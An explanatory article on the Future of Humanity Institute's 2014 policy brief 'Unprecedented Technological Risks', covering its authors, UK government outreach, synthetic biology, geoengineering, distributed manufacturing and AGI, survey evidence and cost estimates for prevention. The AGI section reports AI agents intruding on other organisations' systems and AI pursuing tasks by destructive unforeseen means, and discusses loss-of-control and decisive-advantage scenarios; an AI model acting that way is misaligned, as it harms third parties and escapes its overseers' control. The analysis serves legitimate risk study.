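# "Unprecedented Technological Risks": the Future of Humanity Institute's 2014 policy brief

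## Who wrote the brief and how it reached the UK government

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014) is a twelve-page policy brief about four technologies: synthetic biology (designing and building biological systems, including new pathogens), geoengineering (deliberately altering the Earth's climate), distributed manufacturing (making goods without central factories, as 3D printers do) and artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can think and plan in every domain humans can). Its seven authors expect large benefits from these technologies, but argue that each could also cause a global catastrophe. Because progress may be too sudden for politicians to react once a breakthrough is near, they argue that governments should start preparing before then.

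The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and it ran for nineteen years. Bostrom signed the brief as director, alongside Nick Beckstead, also of FHI. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh each listed FHI as one of two affiliations. The other three did not list FHI: William MacAskill was at Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, Toby Ord at a programme of the Oxford Martin School, and Niel Bowerman, a physicist who had advised the President of the Maldives on climate science, at the Global Priorities Project.

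That project and FHI are two of the four bodies described on the back page. The project studied how to divide scarce resources between causes such as health, education and future generations. It belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the use of evidence to work out how to do the most good. The third body was Ord's programme, the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which had begun in 2011. The fourth was Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Ó hÉigeartaigh's other affiliation.

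In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, Sandberg (2024) partly credits the Oxford Martin School with FHI's turn to policy work, an unlikely direction for a group founded by a philosopher. He writes that the school channelled FHI's first funding and pressed its researchers to answer the "so what?" question of how their work could change anything. FHI had a worse relationship with the Faculty of Philosophy, its formal home. According to FHI's closing statement, the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

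### The terms and the nuclear precedent

*Unprecedented Technological Risks* calls the four technologies dual-use, meaning that they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that could kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. Existential risk is a narrower term, which *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter for the UK government's Chief Scientific Adviser, defines as a risk of humanity's premature extinction, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. The brief singles out synthetic biology and AGI as possible threats to human survival.

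"Unprecedented Technological Risks" calls a risk unprecedented when nothing of its kind has happened yet. Nobody can estimate the probability of such a risk from past frequencies, as insurers do for house fires, or learn to manage it by trial and error, since the first error might be catastrophic.

"Unprecedented Technological Risks" uses nuclear weapons, which posed such a risk in the 1940s, as its historical model. According to the brief, the first atomic bomb was a thousand times as destructive as other weapons, and the hydrogen bomb was a thousand times as destructive again. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki came only six years after Albert Einstein's warning letter to President Roosevelt. People in power took the danger seriously, and President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear catastrophe at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

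The brief omits the context of the Kennedy quotation, which Beckstead and Ord's chapter ties to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy was recalling how likely war with Russia had seemed to him during that standoff, so the quotation gives one man's impression of a single crisis, not the standing risk of nuclear war. The six years measure how quickly a state at war could build a weapon once it had decided to spend enormous sums on it. That supports the authors' worry that politicians may get little warning, but it is weaker evidence about how fast an ordinary field of research moves.

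"Unprecedented Technological Risks" argues that the new technologies would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon requires uranium-235 or plutonium-239, rare materials that governments can guard. According to the brief, small countries and perhaps even terrorist groups are likely to get hold of the new technologies easily once somebody has developed them.

### Bowerman's account of the meetings

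Bowerman's *Good policy ideas that won’t happen (yet)* (2014), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 September, shows that the brief was written for a British audience. Nothing in the brief itself indicates this. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* addresses its first proposals to "a national government or intergovernmental agency". It mentions the British government only once, for commissioning the Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which it recommends as a model.

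Bowerman wrote that the Centre for Effective Altruism had held more than a dozen meetings with UK politicians, party advisers and civil servants over the previous year. He credited most of this work to five of the brief's seven authors (all but Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh), together with Robert Wiblin and Haydn Belfield. The group had generated hundreds of policy options on subjects including extinction risk, poverty, animal suffering, scientific progress and the quality of government decisions. Policymakers found many of the ideas interesting, but set aside the overwhelming majority of those they saw without investigating further.

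The obstacles were mostly political. Some ideas would have cost the government money, and others would have cost some voters money, even if they saved other voters more. Disaster shelters were too weird, and more immigration was too unpopular. Special interests could have blocked a minimum size for the crates that hold pregnant pigs. Bowerman concluded that the proposals with the best chance were those that required almost no money or political capital.

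The group looked properly into a much smaller number of ideas. Several of those also failed, and Bowerman describes two in detail. One was an Intergovernmental Panel on Biotechnological Risk, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Stephen Stedman, a former UN assistant secretary-general, had already tried to set one up. As Bowerman understood it, Stedman consulted more than fifty experts, found neither a senior figure willing to champion the panel nor a general belief that it would succeed, and returned his remaining funding.

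Bowerman offers a few explanations. The IPCC could report a consensus because climate scientists largely had one, whereas biologists still disagreed about whether creating novel dangerous pathogens in the laboratory did more harm than good. IPCC authors also work unpaid, which put off potential champions. Incentives differed too. Climate scientists who raised the alarm kept their freedom to do research and brought more money into their field, while biologists who did so would mostly be asking for restrictions and burdens on themselves and their colleagues. The difference in incentives looks like the hardest obstacle to remove, since further research might settle a scientific disagreement but would not change who bears the burden of the rules.

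The other idea was for a science and technology committee of the House of Commons or the House of Lords to hold an inquiry into unprecedented technological risk. This appealed because the government has to reply in writing to such a committee's report. But these committees rely on evidence from witnesses and do no original research. Bowerman thought strong recommendations unlikely because so little work had been done on policy responses to existential risk and there was no consensus about them. The group would also have needed several sympathetic committee members, including one keen enough to give the inquiry a large share of their time. Ord's *Three lines of defence* later reached a parliamentary inquiry as written evidence on managing extreme risks.

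The group gained access to officials more easily than it had expected, and officials accepted that there was a problem more readily than Bowerman had anticipated. The conversation then moved on to what government should do, a subject on which he felt the group "had the least to say". Officials expected the group to work on the problem rather than doing so themselves. Bowerman also mentions significant disagreement, even within FHI, on key elements of what to do about existential risk.

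It seems odd beside a brief with sixteen recommendations, but the two can be more or less reconciled because the authors present their list as "an informed starting point" for policy experts to revise. Bowerman also draws a helpful distinction between a response, an outcome somebody wants (such as lower emissions), and a policy, a way of achieving it (such as a cap-and-trade scheme). He thought that people worried about existential risk from AI were still gathering information and defining the problem, with only limited work on responses. He concluded that the group should put more effort into finding solutions and building coalitions of people who agreed there was a problem.

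Bowerman reports that the brief circulated widely through several departments and that senior civil servants, advisers and politicians read it, but he names no department or reader. His claim is plausible, but he was a co-author describing his own success, and he was writing on behalf of a project that was raising money at the time. The cover is dated September 2014, yet by the 14th of that month he was already describing the wide circulation in the past tense. Officials had probably been reading a version before the published one.

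### The chapter for the Chief Scientific Adviser

Bowerman's other reported success is easier to verify. Mark Walport, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, had invited the group to write a chapter on existential risk for his first annual report. Beckstead and Ord wrote it, and the Oxford Martin School (2014) announced the report's publication on 19 November 2014. Bowerman does not say whether the brief prompted the invitation.

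The chapter appears in a companion volume of evidence, which carries a notice that the views in it are not the policy of any government. The main report, *Innovation* (Walport and Craig, 2014), also describes the chapters as their authors' personal views, but treats them as the evidence base for the Chief Scientific Adviser's calls for action.

The brief and the chapter share much of their wording. Both use the same sentence to describe nuclear fission as the first technology to create the possibility of destroying most or all of the world's population. Both also warn, in identical words, that AI could give a single country a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals.

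The chapter drops distributed manufacturing and keeps geoengineering mainly in a one-page case study by Huw Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who use it to illustrate what extreme technological risks have in common, such as putting more power into fewer hands. The chapter's two full sections on particular technologies cover engineered pathogens and AI.

The chapter's tone is more cautious than the brief's. The brief grants that its scenarios might seem outlandish, but says experts have "widely recognised" them "as significant risks". Beckstead and Ord call nearly the same scenarios "potential low-probability high-impact events". The brief's cover says that more accessible synthetic biology "would" enable terrorist groups to make pathogens more dangerous than smallpox, while the chapter's opening pages say that advances in biotechnology "may" make such weapons possible, and do not mention terrorists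 until later. The brief also reprints a long worst-case story by the American judge Richard Posner, in which a terrorist seeds airports with incurable smallpox and the human race dies out. Beckstead and Ord only cite Posner, and add that pandemics currently pose a greater threat than the engineered kind they describe. They also hedge their AI survey figures far more heavily.

Beckstead and Ord also make an argument, missing from the brief, that humanity has more to fear from its own inventions than from nature. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the chance of natural extinction were 1 in 500 per century, the chance of lasting this long would be (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. They repeat the calculation for *Homo erectus*, which survived for some 1.8 million years, using a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century, and report that both answers are below 2%, though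 the second is about 2.7%. The error hardly affects their conclusion that natural extinction must be rare. A more serious problem is that nobody would be around to do the calculation if humanity had died out, so a long record of survival is weaker evidence than it seems.

No such record exists for man-made risks. When Beckstead and Ord were writing, nuclear weapons had existed for only about seventy years, and if Kennedy's recollection is any guide, one crisis in that time came very close to war. They find it "rather unclear" that humanity could get through 500 or 5,000 centuries with risks like these without a technological catastrophe. This modest claim would hold even if the risk were much lower than Kennedy's odds, since a 1% risk per century would leave under a 1% chance of surviving 500 centuries.

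The biggest cut is to the policies. The brief's sixteen recommendations run from screening orders at DNA synthesis companies to compulsory insurance for risky laboratories. Beckstead and Ord end by asking government to consider existential risks in its horizon scanning (the routine search for future threats and opportunities), foresight programmes, risk assessments and policy research. They go slightly further in their section on pathogens, where they call for adaptive regulation and an intelligence service to watch for misuse, but they give no details. They also leave out the brief's dollar estimate of the value of prevention. They give no reason for any of these differences.

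Walport and Craig discuss the chapter in a single, unenthusiastic paragraph of the main report. They mention it while warning against the "Pandora's box" argument, the idea that a new technology may set off unforeseen consequences that endanger the human race. They describe Beckstead and Ord's subject as a "very narrow class of risk", events that are conceivable in principle but about which there is little evidence. They accept that somebody must constantly scan the horizon for such events, but point out that Pandora's box has been open since the earliest humans discovered fire.

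Walport and Craig also disagree with the brief's general approach. "Unprecedented Technological Risks" calls for governments to treat such risks as a single class, because the prudent responses are often similar even though the technologies differ. Walport and Craig consider it a mistake to discuss innovation in generic terms. With a genetically modified organism, they want to know which gene, in what organism, and for what purpose. By that standard, "synthetic biology" is too broad a category to assess.

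## The four technologies and the evidence for each risk

The Future of Humanity Institute's brief covers all four technologies in two pages, which leaves little room for the detail that Walport and Craig asked for. It describes a route to catastrophe for each technology, with at most two footnotes. It also gives one estimate for technological risk as a whole, from participants at a 2008 Oxford conference, who put the chance of a technologically induced global catastrophe in the next century at "greater than ten percent".

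### The ten percent figure

That number comes from an informal questionnaire whose results Sandberg and Bostrom published in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008). Participants guessed how likely various disasters were before 2100. The report doesn't state how many people answered, gives no total for technological catastrophe, and doesn't list geoengineering. The closest figure to such a total is a median of 19% for human extinction from any cause, including natural ones.

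Still, the brief's claim more or less follows from the answers. The median estimate was 10% for an engineered pandemic that kills at least a billion people, and 10% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) killing that many. The chance of at least one of several disasters can't be lower than the chance of any single one, so the typical total could hardly have been below 10%. If the risks are independent, combining those two medians with 5% for AI and 1% for a nanotechnology accident gives about 24%.

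The survey's respondents were attending a conference on global catastrophe, so they probably worried about it more than most people do. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. "Unprecedented Technological Risks" mentions none of these limitations, and later uses the 10% figure to estimate what prevention is worth.

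### Synthetic biology

According to the brief, natural selection limits how destructive a disease can be. Beckstead and Ord explain in their chapter that a germ that was deadly and contagious enough would wipe out its hosts. Engineers could ignore that limit and combine traits that occur separately in nature, such as high lethality and a long delay before symptoms. The brief also claims that the knowledge and equipment needed may be modest next to what a nuclear weapon requires, so a single undetected terrorist group could plausibly engineer such a disease.

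"Unprecedented Technological Risks" illustrates the danger with Posner's story of smallpox released in airports, and the story's arithmetic nearly works. If "several thousand" first victims means 5,000, and each infects 5.5 others, the sixth round of infection adds 5,000 × 5.5⁶, or about 138 million cases, which is more than Posner's 100 million. Six rounds fit into his month only if each takes about five days, but his victims infect others over the 12 to 14 days before their symptoms appear. If infections were spread evenly over that period, each round would take six or seven days on average, and the story would need five or six weeks. That discrepancy is small. The story depends far more on Posner's assumption that the virus kills everyone it infects and that no vaccine can stop it, and the arithmetic doesn't show how likely such a virus is.

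Beckstead and Ord cite firmer evidence from 2001, when Australian researchers accidentally made a normally non-lethal mouse virus kill 60% of infected mice, even mice immune to the original. This is evidence that engineering can make a disease deadlier, but not that one group could combine every dangerous trait and deploy the result. They also quote George Church, a pioneer of synthetic biology, who thought misuse was unlikely but could have worse consequences than chemical or nuclear weapons.

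No terrorist group had caused an engineered pandemic by late 2026, so the risk remains unprecedented in the brief's sense. The brief doesn't consider that AI might make such an attack easier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that 73% of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, though biologists might answer differently.

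### Geoengineering

Geoengineering could cool the planet by putting sulphate particles in the atmosphere, and "Unprecedented Technological Risks" describes the technology as "already within reach". It warns that as warming gets worse, one country or even a private group might decide to act alone while the side effects remain poorly understood. The side effects it lists are drought, acid rain and ozone depletion.

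Those could do enormous harm, but the brief doesn't explain how they would kill hundreds of millions of people. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, describes a more convincing way this could happen. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If the injections stopped, temperatures would rise rapidly towards the level they would have reached without them, perhaps too fast for farmers to know what to plant. Responsible operators would have strong reasons to continue, so Baum's main concern is a "double catastrophe", in which a war or pandemic halts the injections and rapid warming then hits the survivors. He thinks this could even cause human extinction. The case study in Beckstead and Ord's chapter also mentions sudden warming, but the brief doesn't.

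Baum's route doesn't fit well with the brief's lone actor. Someone who cooled the planet slightly for a year or two would have masked little warming, so stopping would probably do little damage. The danger builds up over decades of large-scale cooling, which would give other countries time to object.

Nobody had tried cooling on that scale by late 2026. In 2022 Make Sunsets, a small American company, began releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide and selling "cooling credits" for them, but it released far too little of the gas to affect the climate. "Unprecedented Technological Risks" was therefore right that a private group might act without an international agreement, though these releases don't show whether one could do so on a dangerous scale.

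### Distributed manufacturing

The brief's evidence on distributed manufacturing is a news report about a working 3D-printed gun. If people can make weapons at home, governments lose some of the control they have when weapons come from factories. But printed guns don't threaten hundreds of millions of lives. The catastrophic risk depends on a home fabricator that assembles products with atomic precision. The brief gives no evidence that anybody could build one and no date by which they might, and nobody had built one by late 2026.

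The brief argues that such a machine would make arms control far harder, and that the first country to have it might gain economic and military power quickly enough to start an arms race. The cover also warns of nuclear proliferation "on a much wider scale". The brief never explains this warning, which is hard to reconcile with its own point that nuclear weapons need rare materials. A fabricator might produce equipment for enriching uranium, but it couldn't make uranium from other elements, because it only rearranges atoms.

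Participants in the 2008 poll put the chance of nanotechnology weapons killing a billion people at 10%, and the chance of AI doing so at 5%. Nanotechnology seems to have lost more credibility as a risk since 2014 than the brief's other three.

### Artificial general intelligence

"Unprecedented Technological Risks" argues that progress from a machine roughly as capable as a person to AGI far beyond human ability could be swift, because the machine would have some advantages no person has. It could run on more hardware and communicate faster, and its developers could edit it or make copies that all pursue the same goal.

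The brief doesn't spell out the mechanism. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the usual one, an "intelligence explosion", in which a human-level machine creates a more intelligent one, which creates a more intelligent one still. The brief argues that whoever controlled the result could gain a decisive strategic advantage. A large enough lead in any one of strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research or economic productivity might be enough.

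The leader's advantage depends on how long its head start is compared with this rapid phase. If rivals are six months behind and the phase, which begins at human level, lasts ten years, they will be in it too for nearly all of that time. If it lasts a month, the leader may finish before they begin. The brief does not estimate the length of either the head start or the phase.

AI could also cause harm by accident, without a race or any ambition for power. According to the brief, even the primitive AI of 2014 sometimes behaved very unpredictably to complete its tasks, and a system with more than human ability might do something highly destructive as an unforeseen way of finishing its task. The brief gives no example, but this part of the argument looks stronger now. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, refers to several incidents in the preceding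 months in which AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems.

An intrusion falls far short of a global catastrophe, but some researchers think the gap is narrowing. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

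### The surveys behind the AI figures

AGI is the only one of the four technologies for which the brief gives separate probabilities. According to the brief, leading AI researchers surveyed in 2012 gave a 10% chance that AGI capable of most human jobs would arrive within two decades, and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050. It also reports that leading researchers saw a 7% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome or "existential catastrophe".

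The footnote for the dates cites a different survey, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), which polled people at an FHI conference in January 2011. Thirty-five replied, of whom eight worked mainly in AI and robotics and six in philosophy. The survey asked about machines that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, and the median answers were a 10% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2050. Those dates match the brief's sentence, but the survey's year doesn't, the respondents weren't all leading AI researchers, and the question wasn't about most jobs.

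Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–13 is a much better match. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One of the four groups they surveyed was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, whom they contacted in 2013. Twenty-nine replied, and their median estimates were a 10% chance of HLMI by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. If this survey was the source, the brief's phrase "within two decades" is oddly cautious, since 2024 was only ten years away.

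The brief's cited source for the 7% figure is a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited, not a survey. In Müller and Bostrom's published survey results, the most-cited researchers gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of 8%, so the brief may contain an early version of the same figure. The other groups ranged from 6%, among members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, to 24%, among participants in AGI conferences. These are averages, which a few very worried people can pull upwards, though Beckstead and Ord mistakenly attribute them to the "median respondent". The brief also reports that researchers thought "very good outcomes" most likely, but the most-cited group gave 20% to "extremely good" and 40% to "on balance good".

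A more serious omission is the survey's findings on speed. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. The most-cited group's median answers were 5% and 50%. The brief should have reported that these experts thought a very fast jump unlikely, because its case for a decisive strategic advantage relies on swift progress. Even so, a 5% chance is hardly negligible given the stakes.

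Beckstead and Ord used the same survey and warned against taking it at face value. AI researchers are experts at building AI, not at forecasting its effects on society, and predictions about AI have a mixed record. The percentages express personal confidence, not measured chances. The 71 people who didn't reply may also have held different views. Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 of them for an answer and got two replies, too few to show whether the non-respondents' views differed. Both expected HLMI sooner than the group's median.

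The chapter also includes contrary evidence that the brief leaves out. About twenty leading researchers met in February 2009 for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The subgroup on long-term outcomes reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. It wanted scientists to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, but it also favoured more research on verifying how complex systems behave.

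Beckstead and Ord object, fairly, that the panel included none of the researchers or members of the public who were worried, and that it gave no reasons for its scepticism. But if AI researchers aren't experts at forecasting, their worries should be discounted as much as their reassurances. Beckstead and Ord conclude only that nobody could rule out a real risk, which is about as much as the evidence supported in 2014.

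### Later surveys and AI in 2026

Grace and colleagues put similar questions to a far larger group in 2023. They used a stricter definition of HLMI, under which unaided machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | "Extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 conference participants | 2028 | 2050 | no average given |
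| Müller and Bostrom, 2013 | 29 of the most-cited AI authors | 2024 | 2050 | 8% (mean) |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | all 170 respondents | 2022 | 2040 | 18% (mean) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI authors | 2027 | 2047 | 9% (mean), 5% (median) |

These forecasts are unstable. Only a year earlier, a similar survey had put the 50% date at 2060. Wording matters even more. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two questions seem to describe nearly the same thing. Only 15% of the researchers they contacted took part. Respondents gave a median 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI, which is still low but twice what the most-cited group had given a decade before.

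Some participants disliked the survey as a whole. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it invited speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism. Grace replies that it is important to find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

A larger survey avoided the problem by using an open question. It asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concluded from the survey that existential threat was not their main worry. This contradicts Grace and colleagues less than it seems to, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation first.

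AI researchers may have become more supportive of slowing AI development since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, only about 35% of respondents preferred slower progress, while 38% preferred faster. The questions and samples differ, so the comparison is rough.

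The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is under half, and the index excludes nursing, plumbing and all other work that people can't do remotely, so HLMI, as Müller and Bostrom defined it, had not arrived by late 2026. But after such a rise in thirteen months, 2050 no longer looks like an early date for it.

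The evidence on rapid improvement is mixed. The evaluation group METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

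Doubling the pace of research is much less dramatic than the brief's leap to AGI that vastly outstrips people. But in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned of "a real risk" that automated research would push AI's capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. Conitzer argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about how such a process would turn out. If AI accelerated one developer's research and not its rivals', that developer might begin to build a decisive lead. Doubling its pace could open a sizeable gap if the advantage lasted for years.

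## What prevention is worth and why it is neglected

Putting a price on prevention requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, however shaky. "Unprecedented Technological Risks" uses the 10% figure from the 2008 conference poll and concludes that insuring the world against technological catastrophe is worth "at least $200 billion each year".

### The $200 billion calculation

"Unprecedented Technological Risks" starts from world output, which was about $70 trillion a year. It adds up the output of all future years using a discount rate, which makes income count for less the later it arrives. At a rate of 3% and with no economic growth, the whole future is worth $70 trillion ÷ 0.03, or about $2,333 trillion. That is only 33 years' output, because distant years count for almost nothing.

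They then spread the 10% risk evenly over the century, at 0.1% a year, and assume that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of all this value. The expected loss (the probability of a loss multiplied by its size) is

$2,333 trillion × 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ $233 billion a year,

which they round down to $200 billion. It comes to a third of one per cent of world output. The result changes a lot if one assumption changes and the others stay the same:

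| Changed assumption | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| None | $233 billion |
| Discount rate of 5% | $140 billion |
| Risk of 1% per century | $23 billion |
| Economic growth of 2% a year, forever | $700 billion |
| Catastrophe destroys all future value | $2.3 trillion |

The loss of a tenth is a cautious assumption, as the authors say. At a 3% discount rate, the world would lose about a tenth of the present value of its future output if all production stopped for three and a half years and then recovered completely. An event that killed billions of people would probably cause a larger loss. The assumption that the risk is spread evenly over the century is harder to defend. Nobody could build AGI or an atomically precise fabricator in 2014, so much of the century's risk must have lain decades ahead, and $233 billion was probably too high for 2014 and too low for some later years.

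"Insuring" is also slightly misleading, since no insurer could compensate the world afterwards. The $233 billion is the value of removing the entire risk for a year. A measure that removed 1% of it would be worth about $2.3 billion a year, and a $1 billion programme would have to remove about 0.4% of it to break even. "Unprecedented Technological Risks" never estimates how much risk any measure would remove, so a government couldn't use the figure to judge whether a measure is worth its cost.

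The figure of 0.1% a year happens to match the extinction rate in the Stern Review of 2006. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, cites Stern's rate next to the 2008 poll and notes that this rate amounts to a 9.5% risk over a hundred years. But the match is weak evidence for the brief's estimate, because Stern's rate covers only extinction, while the brief's 10% includes catastrophes that most people might survive.

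Simon Beard, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, explains in the forum discussion *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* that Stern wasn't really estimating the risk either. Stern rejected most economic arguments for discounting, so the only reason left to prefer wellbeing today was that there might be no tomorrow. According to Beard, Stern picked the highest rate that wouldn't sound alarmist. Beard points out that about 0.8% of the British population dies each year, so a 0.1% rate implies that extinction accounts for more than a tenth of expected deaths in the near future.

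Stern's reasoning also casts doubt on the 3% discount rate. If the chance of extinction were the only reason to discount, and the economy didn't grow, the rate would be 0.1%. The expected loss would then be $7 trillion a year, thirty times the brief's figure.

### The argument from future generations

"Unprecedented Technological Risks" also makes a second, non-monetary argument, that human extinction would prevent everyone who might have lived later from being born. It quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in 1983 put the number of these people at 500 trillion. Sagan assumed that the population would stay at five billion, that people would live about 100 years, and that the species would last another ten million years.

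Bostrom goes further, estimating that there could be 10¹⁶ future lives if a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. By that standard, almost any expense that reduces the risk at all is justified.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction undermines such valuations. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. A policy that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r. The policy is therefore worth f × v, the product of the two, which doesn't depend on r. Halving this century's risk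 is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Even eliminating it is worth only one century of existence, because the same risk returns in the next century.

The brief has this problem too. If the chance of extinction were 0.1% a year, humanity could expect to last about another 1,000 years, and Sagan's 500 trillion people would shrink to about 50 billion. The brief's 10% includes milder catastrophes, so the chance of extinction should be lower. But for humanity to expect to last ten million years, a constant annual risk would have to be ten thousand times lower than 0.1%.

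Thorstad allows one exception to his argument. Under what he calls the "time of perils" hypothesis, the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If the risk were 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasted fifty centuries, the same cut would be worth a tenth of a century. He doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will make humanity safe quickly enough. In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI will do so.

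*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post replying to Thorstad, treats advanced AI as a danger that humanity may have to survive only once, unlike nuclear war, which stays possible for as long as the weapons exist. A benign superintelligence might also remove the other dangers. The post's author would give a 5% or 10% probability to something securing humanity's long-term survival, and when a reader asked why 5%, replied that it was a subjective judgement. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* similarly objects that Thorstad's conclusion requires the odds of an extremely safe future to be close to zero.

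The objection works mathematically. In Thorstad's own model, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth 160 centuries if the risk fell to 0.01% per century after two dangerous centuries. Even a 5% chance of that fall adds eight centuries to the cut's expected value, compared with a tenth of a century in the simplest model. But almost all of the value of prevention then depends on a probability that is more or less a guess.

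### Counting only people alive today

A government may not need to settle any of this. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on prevention than governments do now. They complain that the argument from future generations "overshoots", because governments that took it seriously would cut pensions and medical care to pay for things like sealed underground colonies, and voters would throw them out.

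Their example is a package of measures for the United States, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They put the cost at under $400 billion over ten years, and assume the package would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than nine billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 American lives. US agencies value a life by how much people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

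Shulman and Thornley estimate how much risk the measures would remove, which the brief does not, but this is the least well-supported number in their calculation. They defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours, and to accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their most cautious valuation, the measures break even if they reduce the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 3% of the total risk Shulman and Thornley assume for the decade. That seems achievable, but they built the total from estimates by Ord, who co-wrote the brief, so their calculation is hardly an independent check on it.

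The argument about pandemics is stronger because it is based on a disaster that has happened. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year. Reducing that risk to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) gets much larger numbers for AI alone. He values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. His main scenario assumes a 1% risk of extinction, realised after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy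 is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until the danger has passed. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across ten million simulations that used different assumptions and gave no weight to future generations.

This is about 24 times the share of output in the brief's calculation. The difference comes mostly from what each calculation counts. "Unprecedented Technological Risks" counts lost production, values the entire future at 33 years' output, and assumes that a catastrophe destroys a tenth of that value. Jones counts people's lives, values each at 180 years' consumption, and assumes that everyone dies.

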